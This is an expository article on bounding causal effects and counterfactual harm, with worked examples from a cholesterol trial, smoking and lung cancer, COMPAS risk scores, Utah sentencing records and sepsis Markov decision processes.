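Anyone can check a bound from a linear program without solving the program again, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the software that solved it or the company that ran the software.

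Here is a smaller example. In a trial where everybody complies, 70% of people recover with the treatment and 40% with the baseline. Let a be the share who recover either way, s the share saved, h the share harmed and n the share who recover neither way. Then

(1) a + s = 0.7

(2) a + h = 0.4

(3) a + s + h + n = 1

and no share is negative. How large can h be?

Subtracting equation (1) from equation (3) gives h + n = 0.3. Since n cannot be negative, h is at most 0.3. The certificate consists of the multipliers −1, 0 and 1 for equations (1), (2) and (3). A checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. If the coefficient of h in the sum is at least 1 and the coefficients of the other unknowns are at least 0, the number on the right is a valid upper bound on h.

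The multipliers 0, 1 and 0 also pass, but they give an upper bound on h of 0.4, which is valid but not sharp. If a developer claims that h is at most 0.2 and submits −1, −0.25 and 1, the right-hand side comes to 0.2, but the checker rejects the certificate because the coefficient of h is 0.75 and that of a is −0.25.

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest valid upper bound is another linear program, called the dual. By a standard theorem, when the original program has a best value, the dual has the same best value, so an exact bound always has a certificate. To prove that 0.3 is sharp, the developer can also submit a model that reaches it, with a = 0.1, s = 0.6, h = 0.3 and n = 0. The checker only has to check that these numbers satisfy the three equations.

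The lower bound of 0.392 in the cholesterol trial has an equally simple certificate. Take the share of the drug group who took the drug and improved, add the share of the placebo group who did neither, and subtract the total of all 16 shares:

0.473 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.392

For a lower bound, each type's coefficient in this sum must be no larger than its coefficient in the average effect. The coefficient in the average effect is 1 for helped types, −1 for harmed types and 0 for the rest. Each comparison in the table below has the certificate's coefficient on the left and the average effect's on the right.

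| Takes the drug | Improves neither way | Helped | Harmed | Improves either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ −1 | −1 ≤ 0 |
| Only if assigned it | 0 ≤ 0 | 1 ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ −1 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| Only if not assigned it | −1 ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ −1 | −1 ≤ 0 |
| Always | −1 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ −1 | 0 ≤ 0 |

All 16 comparisons hold, so the effect is at least 0.392 in every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions and reproduces the results.

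Balke's software produces formulas that work for any results. It lists all the corner points of the region of valid multipliers, and each corner gives one formula. Eight formulas are for the lower bound and eight are for the upper. The sharp lower bound is the largest value given by its eight formulas, and the sharp upper bound is the smallest value given by the other eight.

A checker still has to confirm separately that the equations match the types. The certificate also treats the observed shares as exact. Balke and Pearl did the same, so their interval does not account for sampling error, although they had only 337 patients.

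### Results that would refute the assumptions

Some results are impossible if the assumptions hold. Suppose 60% of the drug group take the drug and improve, while 70% of the placebo group obtain the drug and don't improve. Then at least 60% of all patients would improve on the drug and at least 70% would not, which adds up to 130%. Such a result would mean that either the groups were not comparable or the assignment affected the outcome other than through the drug, perhaps because doctors gave one group better advice about diet.

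The instrumental inequality consists of four conditions. Each requires that a share from one group and a share from the other add up to no more than 1. The two shares describe opposite outcomes under the same treatment, so no patient type can count towards both. In the cholesterol trial, the four sums are 0.473, 0.139, 0.396 and 0.992.

Balke and Pearl prove that results satisfying all four conditions can always come from some model that meets the assumptions, so no other test based only on assignment, treatment and outcome could use those results to refute the assumptions. But passing does not confirm the assumptions, because a small direct effect of the assignment on the outcome may not raise any sum above 1.

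The sum of 0.992 is a reason for suspicion. It combines the share of the placebo group that did not improve (91.9%) with the share of the drug group that skipped the drug and improved (7.3%). If the assumptions hold, about 19% of the patients who would skip the drug improve without it (0.073 of 0.388), compared with only about 1% of those who would take it (0.008 of 0.612), which is a surprisingly large difference.

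The 50-unit cut-off may explain this, because a patient in the drug group who took 40 units counts as not having taken the drug, even though 40 units may be enough to lower cholesterol. That would undermine a popular estimate of the effect among patients who take the drug only if assigned it, 0.465 ÷ 0.612 = 0.760. The interval from 0.392 to 0.780 is safer because its endpoints depend only on data from the placebo group and the patients who took more than 50 units.

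Balke and Pearl were unwilling to base advice on the interval because "more than 50 units" covers many different doses. They repeated the analysis for doses between 87 and 101 units, making no assumption about the effects of smaller doses and requiring a fall in cholesterol of 38 points. The interval widened to between 0.262 and 0.868, mostly because only 39.4% of the drug group took that much.

### When there are too many types

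The number of types grows very quickly in larger problems. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond to it in four ways. With two causes there are 16 possible responses, with three 256, with four 65,536, and with five more than four billion. Each combination of responses needs its own unknown share, so the program soon becomes too large to write down.

When a model has several independent hidden factors, the probability of a combination of their states is the product of two or more unknowns, so the equations are no longer linear. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with just three yes-or-no variables, each of the two hidden factors needs 32 states. An analyst could treat the two factors as one, which keeps the program linear. But this admits models in which the factors depend on each other, so the interval may be wider than necessary.

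Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even for polytrees, which are diagrams with at most one route between any two variables. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which is an open question. Their proof uses an exact translation of causal models into networks of credal sets.

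The cholesterol trial is easy even though the general problem is hard in the worst case, and formulas exist for some larger problems, including certain sequences of decisions. The worst-case hardness still affects what a checker can expect from a developer. One model that fits the data is enough to show that harm could reach some level, but showing that harm can't exceed some level means covering all the models that fit. Outside linear programs, there may be no short certificate for that.

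### Inner and outer approximations

In practice, Zaffalon and colleagues sample models. They start with random probabilities for the hidden factors and adjust them step by step until the model fits the data. The resulting model gives a single value for the counterfactual probability. They repeat the process from other starting points to get other models and values, then report the range from the smallest value to the largest.

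Every reported value comes from a model that fits the data, so the range is an inner approximation. It may be narrower than the true range, which makes it unsafe as a guarantee. In the small example above, harm can be as high as 0.3. If a few runs found only models with harm of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.21, the reported range would be 0.05 to 0.21. A regulator with a limit of 0.25 might then approve the treatment, although a model with harm of 0.3 fits the data just as well.

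Zaffalon and colleagues also calculate how far the true ends are likely to lie beyond the range found by the search. In tests on artificial problems, the method was accurate in a fair number of runs. The calculation is useful for exploring a problem, but it only gives probabilities about the search.

Other solvers approach the true bounds from outside. Duarte and colleagues (2023) write the problem as a polynomial program and use branch and bound, which splits the set of possible models into pieces. For each piece, the solver works on an easier problem that allows all the same models and some extra ones, so its maximum can't be lower than the true maximum for that piece. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns an outer approximation, which is a range that contains the true bounds.

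The two approaches work well together. Suppose an outer solver shows that harm is at most 0.34 and sampling finds a model with harm of 0.29. The sharp upper bound then lies between 0.29 and 0.34. A regulator with a limit of 0.35 can approve the treatment, and one with a limit of 0.25 knows that more computing won't bring the bound below that limit.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) combines many of these methods in one Python package with a common interface, which should help analysts who would otherwise write their own code. But the common interface also makes it easy to swap an outer method for an inner one without noticing, so anyone who publishes an interval should state which kind it is.

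Outcomes on a continuous scale, such as cholesterol levels, are harder still, because patients can respond in infinitely many ways. Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) show that even smooth causal models can leave the interval uninformative. Suppose an analyst asks what the average cholesterol level of treated patients who measured 200 would have been without treatment. Unless the analyst limits how sharply the functions in the model can bend, the answer could be almost anything in the possible range. Trial data can't establish the right limit, because it concerns how hidden factors work. Grouping outcomes, as Balke and Pearl did with their 28-point cut-off, avoids the problem, but the analyst can then answer only a cruder question.

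### Risk scores in court

COMPAS is a commercial algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses ProPublica's data to bound several counterfactual measures of fairness, which concern how a defendant's score would change if their race, age or sex were different.

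They divided each gap in scores into three parts. The direct effect is the algorithm's response to the characteristic itself. The indirect effect works through the characteristic's influence on the defendant's charge or criminal record. The spurious effect comes from other factors associated with both the characteristic and the score, such as where people live. The table shows effects on the probability of a score above 5 out of 10.

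| Characteristic | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American or not | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Over 30 or under | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Male or female | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

(For age, the direct effect is that of treating a defendant over 30 as under 30.)

The interval for race is only 0.042 wide, mainly because of the causal diagram. Rho and colleagues built the diagram with an algorithm that looks for causal structure in data, then adjusted it using background knowledge. In the final version, race has no effect on the score, either directly or through criminal record. The spurious effect must then equal the gap of 0.254 observed in the data. The interval reflects sampling error and the estimation method, not uncertainty about counterfactuals.

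The diagram also implies that changing a defendant's race would not change their score, so Rho and colleagues find that COMPAS meets one common definition of counterfactual fairness for race. Yet they describe the 0.235 to 0.277 as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American. That can't be right under their diagram, where that range only compares two groups of people. The diagram is also doubtful, because their own introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, on the grounds that racial bias may lead judges to treat the same conduct more strictly.

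The intervals for age and sex are mostly too wide to be of much use. The interval for the spurious effect of age is 0.58 wide in the published table but 0.42 in the text. Rho and colleagues report that scores fall when defendants are older, but their interval for this version of the direct effect, −0.235 to 0.001, just includes zero.

None of these intervals is a guaranteed bound. Rho and colleagues sampled 4,000 models for each characteristic and kept the middle 95% of the values, so the intervals exclude the models with the most extreme effects. They suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case, but that would still be an inner approximation, because unsampled models could have more extreme effects. An auditor would need an outer approximation, which covers every possible value, to rule out a large direct effect of age.

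### Using part of a causal diagram

Analysts rarely know the whole causal diagram, but they often know part of it. They may be sure, for example, that a treatment can't change a patient's age. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) adds this kind of knowledge to the program as extra equations. The method can also combine separate data sets, such as one that records age and another that records blood pressure, even if none records both.

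They tested the method on 1,000 simulated populations for each setting and bounded the share of people whom a treatment saves. The simulated trials determine the average effect, so intervals for the share harmed would have the same widths. The table gives the average widths.

| Added information | Trial and survey only | Best earlier method | Xie and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | 0.214 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
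| Six characteristics, recorded separately | 0.397 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| One characteristic and one mediator | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.231 |

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment works, such as the level of a drug in the blood. Most of the narrowing comes from using a single characteristic, which earlier methods could do. With six characteristics, combining them all narrows the interval by only 0.008 more on average than using the best one alone.

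With characteristics alone, the program stays linear, so each bound can have a certificate like the one for the cholesterol trial. Mediators add equations in which unknowns multiply each other. Xie and Li warn that a solver may then stop at a local optimum, a value better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If this happens while the solver is looking for the largest possible share harmed, it reports an upper bound that is too low. Some of the extra narrowing from the mediator could therefore be an error, and a developer relying on it would need a solver that returns outer bounds.

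## Smoking and lung cancer: how strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A causal diagram either allows or rules out a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome. In sensitivity analysis, researchers allow a hidden cause, assume a limit on its strength, and work out which conclusions still hold. The method grew out of the 1950s dispute over smoking and lung cancer.

### Fisher's objection

In a large American study by Hammond and Horn, lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 smokers a year and 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers. *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) gives the ratio as 10.7, which differs from 10.4 because the two rates are rounded.

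The statistician R. A. Fisher, a pioneer of randomised experiments, did not accept that smoking caused lung cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he pointed out that nobody could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and make another thousand smoke thirty cigarettes a day. People choose for themselves whether to smoke, and the same genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Fisher presented this explanation as unproven and in need of investigation.

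Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that Fisher found clear differences in smoking habits in 51% of fraternal twin pairs but only 24% of identical twin pairs.

### The Cornfield condition

In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied by working out how strong such a hidden trait would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait. The risk of lung cancer is R with the trait and r without it, whether or not the person smokes. Then

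observed risk ratio = [p₁R + (1 − p₁)r] / [p₀R + (1 − p₀)r].

If only people with the trait get lung cancer, r is zero and the risk ratio is p₁/p₀. If other people get it too, the risk ratio is lower than p₁/p₀, because people without the trait are less common among smokers than among nonsmokers. The ratio p₁/p₀, which is how many times more common the trait is among smokers, must therefore be at least as large as the risk ratio.

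Cornfield and colleagues considered whether an imaginary "hormone X" could explain a risk ratio of 9. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers only because more of them produce the hormone, then producers must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker produced it, at most one non-smoker in nine could.

Even a trait strongly linked to both smoking and lung cancer can fail to explain the association between them. Suppose 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20. The formula gives a risk ratio of 12.4/2.9, or about 4.3, well below the observed 10.7.

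Researchers looked for possible hidden causes. In one study, the "neurotic trait" most strongly linked to smoking was a very frequent urge to break things without any real cause. Poole reports that this trait was 2.6 times as common among smokers, far too small a difference to explain their lung cancer. Fisher's twin figures can't show whether a genetic cause would be strong enough, because they show that genes affect smoking but not how much more common any particular gene is among smokers.

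The condition doesn't prove that no such trait exists. In a comment that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke writes that a ninefold risk only makes it difficult to think of likely candidates. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it was the rapid rise in lung cancer over a few decades that defeated Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. A population's genes can't change that fast. In 1996, a study of identical twins found that lung cancer was more common in the twin who smoked.

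### Differences instead of ratios

The same assumptions also give a formula for the difference in risk:

observed risk difference = (p₁ − p₀)(R − r).

Cornfield and colleagues derived this condition on differences but thought it led to no useful conclusion. Poole shows that it would have helped with coronary artery disease, which killed about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers during the 44 months of Hammond and Horn's study. The risk ratio is only 1.7, so bad temper, which was 2.6 times as common among smokers, passes the Cornfield condition. But only 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers had the trait. A trait whose prevalence differs by 1.2 percentage points can't explain a difference of 1.3 points in deaths, even if everyone who has it dies of the disease.

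Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, object that 1.2 and 1.3 are too close to tell apart, given sampling error. That is true, but the formula still makes the explanation absurd. Even if the trait's prevalence really differed by 3 points, bad temper would have to raise the risk of dying from coronary artery disease by 43 percentage points in under four years. (Ding and VanderWeele also reject bad temper, using an extra assumption, but they write the differences as 0.012% and 0.013%. Their estimate that the trait falls short by a factor of 84 should be about nine.)

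Differences also have a drawback. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the required differences shrink when the trait has more than two forms, as a gene often does, while the condition on ratios stays the same.

### The E-value

The Cornfield condition lets the hidden trait affect cancer as strongly as anyone likes. A better bound limits both links. Let a be the number of times commoner the trait is among smokers, and b the number of times it multiplies the risk of cancer. In the worst case, every smoker has the trait and one in a non-smokers does. Putting those shares into the formula for the risk ratio gives the largest ratio the trait can produce on its own:

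B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by B. The bound is sharp, and it covers any number of hidden factors with any number of levels, if a and b are the largest ratios between any two levels.

If the two links are equally strong, they can explain away an observed ratio RR only if each is at least

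E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding named this number the E-value in 2017. It is 20.95 for Hammond and Horn's ratio (10.73 before rounding) and still 15.52 for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (8.02).

Ding and VanderWeele's bound also holds among smokers alone, so allowing for a hidden trait lowers the minimum probability of necessity (here, the chance that a smoker with lung cancer would have avoided it by not smoking) from 1 − 1/RR to 1 − B/RR.

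| Strength of each link, at most | B | True risk ratio, at least | Smokers with lung cancer who would otherwise have escaped it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 1 | 10.73 | 91% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 5.96 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.86 | 74% |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.04 | 51% |
| 20.95 | 10.73 | 1 | 0% |

A court that required a probability above one half could therefore rule for a typical smoker with lung cancer even if a hidden trait were ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiplied the risk by ten.

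Only the stronger of the two links has to reach the E-value, but people often misread it as a minimum for each link. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), for example, gives the E-value for a risk ratio of 3.6 as 6.66 and describes this as the least that both links would need. But links of 5 and 10.3 would also explain away a ratio of 3.6.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

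Paul Rosenbaum's version, which came before the E-value, suits studies that match people in pairs. It assumes that if two people have the same recorded characteristics, their odds of getting the treatment differ by a factor of at most Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ (odds for one person) / (odds for the other) ≤ Γ.

Suppose researchers pair smokers with similar non-smokers, and exactly one person falls ill in each of 100 pairs. In 80 of those pairs, it is the smoker. If smoking has no effect, the chance that the ill person is the smoker is 1/2 when Γ is 1, and at most Γ/(1 + Γ) when Γ is larger.

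With Γ = 2, that chance is at most 2/3, and 80 or more smokers out of 100 would turn up less than 1% of the time. With Γ = 3, the chance is at most 3/4, and such a result would turn up about 15% of the time, so hidden differences could easily explain it. With a very large number of pairs and the same 80:20 split, sampling error would disappear and only a Γ of at least 4 could explain the result.

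### From a cap to an interval

Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, turns a cap on confounding into an interval for the effect. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state the assumption as follows. Let e(x) be the probability of treatment for people with recorded characteristics x, and e₀(x, u) the probability once hidden factors u are known too. Then

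1/Λ ≤ [e₀/(1 − e₀)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ.

In Tan's model, knowing the hidden factors can change a person's odds of treatment by a factor of at most Λ (lambda). This cap compares each person with the average for similar people, while Rosenbaum's cap, Γ (gamma), compares two similar people with each other. If two people's odds are each within a factor of Λ of the average, they can differ from each other by a factor of up to Λ², so a cap of Λ = 2 guarantees only that Γ is at most 4 (Tan 2022, *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*). Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which cap each one uses.

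The Utah sentencing records are a good test because the answer at each extreme is already known. Judges confined 11% of young offenders. Of those confined, 77% reoffended, compared with 59% of those released. With Λ = 2, hidden factors can put an offender's chance of confinement anywhere from about 6% to about 20%.

The cap also limits the missing outcomes. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a limit on how far the two groups' outcomes can differ under the same treatment. If judges had confined the released group, its reoffending rate would have been between 1/Λ and Λ times the confined group's 77%. The same limits apply to the rate of not reoffending, which was 23% in the confined group. With Λ = 2, the limit on not reoffending is stricter, and it puts the released group's reoffending rate under confinement between 54% and 88.5%. With the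 same Λ, between 29.5% and 79.5% of the confined group would have reoffended if judges had released them.

The lower bound on the effect of confinement combines the smallest possible rate under confinement with the largest under release:

(0.11 × 0.77 + 0.89 × 0.54) − (0.89 × 0.59 + 0.11 × 0.795) = −0.05.

The opposite extremes give an upper bound of 0.31. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) shows that one hidden factor can produce both extremes at once, so subtracting one from the other gives sharp bounds. As the cap rises, the interval widens from a single point to the no-assumption bounds.

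| Cap Λ | Effect of confinement on reoffending | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.26 to 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −0.48 to 0.42 | 0.90 |
| None | −0.55 to 0.45 | 1 |

Most of the widening happens at low values of Λ. At Λ = 3, the interval is already more than half as wide as it would be with no cap.

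Counterfactual harm here is the share of young people who would reoffend if confined but not if released. Even with Λ = 1, which rules out hidden confounding, that share can only be bounded between 0.18 and 0.41. With no cap on confounding, it is between 0 and 0.45. The cap raises the lower bound considerably but hardly lowers the upper one, because it restricts who gets which sentence and leaves open how a person's outcome if confined relates to their outcome if released.

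With more detailed records, it is easy to calculate bounds that are wider than necessary. An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya tries every set of treatment probabilities that the cap allows, including some that contradict the data. Dorn and Guo give an example in which half the people at every value of x get the treatment. The earlier method allows a treatment probability of 2/3 for everyone with x above zero, even though the records show that only half of them were treated.

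With Λ = 2, Dorn and Guo's sharp interval for the average outcome under treatment in this example is −0.27 to 0.27. The earlier interval is wider by a factor of at least √(σ² + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of x, so with σ = 3 it extends at least 0.85 on either side of zero. The earlier interval is valid because it contains the sharp one, but its extra width could make a sound conclusion look fragile. If Dorn and Guo's method uses poor estimates of how outcomes vary with x, its interval becomes too wide rather than too narrow.

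### Breakdown points

An analyst can choose a conclusion and report its breakdown point, the largest cap under which the conclusion holds, instead of choosing a cap and reporting the interval. For the conclusion that confinement increases reoffending in Utah, the breakdown point is Λ = 1.78, the ratio of the two groups' rates of not reoffending (0.41/0.23).

For a rare outcome such as lung cancer, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the average effect that falls to zero when Λ equals the risk ratio. The conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer therefore holds for Λ up to 10.7, which is the Cornfield condition again. This threshold is lower than the E-value of 20.95 because Tan's cap limits only the link between the hidden factor and smoking, so the hidden factor can predict cancer perfectly.

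A claim about counterfactual harm needs a second, cross-world assumption, so one number is not enough. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, instead draw a curve, which they call the breakdown frontier, on a graph with departures from random assignment on one axis and departures from rank invariance on the other. Rank invariance is the assumption that people would keep the same ranking by outcome whether everybody or nobody got the treatment. The curve separates the combinations of departures under which the conclusion holds from those under which the evidence is inconclusive.

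A simplified version covers an outcome that either happens or doesn't. In an invented study, half the patients take a treatment, and 70% of them recover, compared with 40% of the rest. A developer wants to claim that the treatment harms at most 5% of patients. Tan's cap limits the hidden confounding. For most patients, the outcomes with and without treatment agree as often as the recovery rates allow, so the treatment harms none of them if it raises the recovery rate. The remaining patients, called exempt, have the same recovery rates, but their two outcomes can be related in any way.

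| Cap Λ | Largest exempt share under which the claim holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 2.2 | 1.5% |
| Above 2.23 | The claim fails even with no exempt patients |

With Λ = 1, for example, the treatment can harm at most 30% of the exempt patients, because only 30% of them fail to recover when treated. If they make up 17% of all patients, that comes to 5%. At Λ just above 2 the table changes abruptly, because the treatment might then lower the recovery rate, which would mean harm among the other patients too. (The calculation uses outer bounds on harm, so the true frontier may be slightly more generous.)

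In their own application, Masten and Poirier study how having been a child soldier in Uganda affected people's wages. Their conclusions are fairly robust to failures of rank invariance if assignment was random, but much more sensitive to both assumptions if assignment was even slightly nonrandom.

### Is a breakdown point a better guarantee?

Masten and Poirier acknowledge that, given unlimited data, the interval and the breakdown point contain the same information. The choice between them matters more when a developer reports to a regulator, because reporting an interval means choosing a cap, and the developer will be tempted to choose a low one. The Utah records show that confinement does damage on average with a cap of Λ = 1.5, but not with a cap of Λ = 2. Reporting the breakdown point of 1.78 instead lets readers judge for themselves how strong the hidden factors might be. The breakdown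 point is also easier to estimate, because it is a single number even when the effect is only partially identified.

Ding and VanderWeele make a related distinction about assumptions. We can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a result without assuming anything about how strong it really is, but to claim that the true effect is at least some amount, we have to assume and defend an upper limit on the confounder's strength.

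That is also why a breakdown point becomes a guarantee only when somebody accepts that the real confounding is weaker. If the confounding is stronger, only the interval shows how far harm could exceed the regulator's limit. For a claim with a fixed limit, such as harm to at most 5% of patients, the breakdown point is probably the better figure to lead with, provided the developer also publishes the intervals for larger caps.

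### Where does the cap come from?

The main objection to all these methods is that we can't learn the true value of the cap from the data. Every row of the Utah table fits the records equally well, including the first, which assumes no hidden confounding.

Outside evidence can rule out caps on confounding that are too low. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) compares observational records with a randomised trial. If the trial's effect lies outside the interval for a given cap, even after allowing for sampling error, the confounding must be stronger than that cap. For example, if a trial in Utah found that confinement had no average effect, Λ would have to be at least 1.78.

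This gives only a minimum for the confounding, but a guarantee needs a maximum. Even perfect agreement between the trial and the records would not show that Λ is 1, because hidden factors that push the estimate in opposite directions can cancel out. The trial's results must also apply to the same kind of people as those in the records.

Researchers usually argue for a maximum on how strong the hidden factor could be by benchmarking, which means comparing it with measured factors. In an early example, the strongest psychological trait that researchers could find, bad temper, was 2.6 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, so a trait 10.7 times as common seems unlikely.

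To choose Λ in Tan's model, an analyst can leave out a measured characteristic and see how much the odds of treatment change. Suppose half of patients have a severe illness, and doctors treat 30% of them and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. Leaving out severity changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.25, from 1/9 for mild cases to 1/4 for patients overall. An analyst who believes that no hidden factor affects treatment more than severity does can set Λ at 2.25.

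There are good reasons to distrust this number. Researchers measure what is easy to measure, and a doctor's impression that a patient is frail may matter more than anything in the records. Several weak hidden factors can also add up to a strong one. The benchmark also depends on what else is in the records. If they include a test score that almost duplicates severity, leaving out severity alone barely changes the odds, so the benchmark is close to 1 even though severity matters as much as before.

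Recent work extends these tools but still requires judgement. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* gives each of two treatment decisions its own cap, so an analyst has to defend two numbers instead of one. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* presents case studies in which language models assist analyses that use the Cornfield condition and the E-value. A suggested hidden factor, whatever its source, can show that a cap is too low, but finding only weak candidates doesn't rule out a strong one that everyone has missed.

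A checker can confirm the cap directly in one case, when a computer program chooses the action using only recorded inputs and nobody overrides it. Hidden factors can then influence the choice only through those inputs, so Λ is 1 by design, which the checker can verify from the code and logs.

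## Sepsis treatment: bounds on what another policy would have done

The sentencing, drug and smoking cases each involved a single decision. Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, takes a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the last. Researchers train programs to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to teach a program which actions work best. Testing a new program on patients could be dangerous, so researchers look at patients doctors have already treated and ask how they would have fared under the program. For a patient who survived, the probability that they would have died under the program is a probability of counterfactual harm, with the doctors' treatment as the baseline.

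Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, estimated what another policy would have done for simulated sepsis patients by assuming one causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculated bounds over many causal models instead.

### A patient as a Markov decision process

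A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions. At each step the patient is in some state s, the doctor takes an action a, and the patient moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Each step also earns a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

In the sepsis simulator, the state includes the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, each recorded in a few broad levels. The doctor can switch each of three treatments on or off, which gives eight possible actions.

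Transition probabilities describe patients in general, so they don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. Suppose the chance of a blood pressure collapse is 20% under the doctors' treatment and 10% under the program's, and a patient treated by the doctors had a collapse. The program's treatment might have prevented it, or the same hidden circumstances might have caused it anyway.

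To get an answer, an analyst needs a structural causal model, in which the next state is s′ = f(s, a, U), a function of the current state s, the action a and a background state U. The analyst works out which background states could have produced the real transition, then changes the action while keeping those background states. The patient may end up in a different state, so the analyst must repeat the calculation for every state the patient might be in at the next step. The result is a counterfactual Markov decision process, with its own transition probabilities for each step of that patient's record.

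### The Gumbel-max model

In Oberst and Sontag's model, each possible next state s′ gets the score

log P(s′ | s, a) + G(s′),

and the patient moves to the state with the highest score. The G values are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and together they make up the background state.

The same model can be pictured as a race between the patient's possible next states. Each state is assigned a random distance to run, and its speed is its transition probability. The first to finish becomes the patient's next state. A different action changes the speeds but keeps the distances, so the real result gives information about the counterfactual one. The transition probabilities and the patient's record determine a single answer, which analysts estimate by simulating many races.

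Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies counterfactual stability. This assumption says that changing the action or state could have led to a different outcome only if the change multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the real outcome's probability. For example, if a new treatment doubles the probability of staying stable and raises no other outcome's probability by as large a factor, a patient who stayed stable under the old treatment would also have stayed stable under the new one.

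This is a strong cross-world assumption, although it sounds mild. When the only outcomes are survival and death, it implies that the treatment with the higher survival rate never kills anyone who would have survived under the other. The Gumbel-max model therefore always gives the smallest share harmed that the data allow. For the AI controller that lowered a person's risk of harm from 1.2% to 1.0%, the model gives a counterfactual harm of exactly zero, while the two risks alone allow any value up to 1.0%. A developer who used the model to show that a system harmed nobody would have assumed most of that conclusion.

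### Bounds over every compatible model

Without such a model, one could set up a linear program over types, as Balke and Pearl did for the cholesterol trial. Here a type is a complete list of where every action would lead from every state. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves from each has 16⁶⁴ types, about 10⁷⁷, so the program would be too large to write down.

Lally and colleagues prove that the solution nevertheless comes down to short formulas. Let p be the probability of the transition that really happened, and q the probability of the transition the analyst is asking about, from a different state or under a different action. The share of background states that produce both transitions is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1. Dividing by p, because the real transition is known to have happened, gives

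max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q/p).

For the patient whose blood pressure collapsed, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, so the probability that it would also have collapsed under the program is between 0 and 0.5. These bounds are sharp and need no cross-world assumption.

The interval is narrow when the real transition was very likely. If p and q are both 0.9, the counterfactual probability is between 0.89 and 1. When p = 1, it equals q, because observing an event that was certain to happen rules out no background states.

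### From 0 to 1 to a single value

A small example with three states and one action shows the effect extra assumptions can have. From state 0, the process moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose we saw it move from state 0 to state 1 and want to know where it would have gone if it had started in state 1.

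| Next state | Ordinary probability | No assumptions | Gumbel-max | Two assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Only 40% of background states produce the real move. Those could be exactly the 40% that lead from state 1 to state 0, or they could all lead to state 2, so the data don't narrow down the answer at all.

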